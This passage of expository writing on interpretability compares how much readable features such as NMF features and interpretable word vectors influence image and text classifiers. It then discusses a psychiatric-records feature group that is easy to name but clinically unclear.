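The conflict isn't inevitable. Colin and colleagues measured how sensitive each network's class scores were to individual features, and found that the NMF features mattered about as much as the corresponding neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. The Faruqui and Subramanian teams also tested their word vectors on practical tasks, but they scored whole vectors, so their results don't show whether the classifiers relied on the features people could read.

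Even a feature that is both readable and influential may not explain much. In the psychiatric records, the group with the largest weight for moderate risk combines the codes for carriers of an infectious disease and for people who need preventive treatment. The group is easy to name, but a doctor can't tell from it why these patients should be at greater risk of harming themselves. Tran and colleagues note that infectious diseases seem only remotely related to psychiatric problems, and leave a full clinical investigation to later work.
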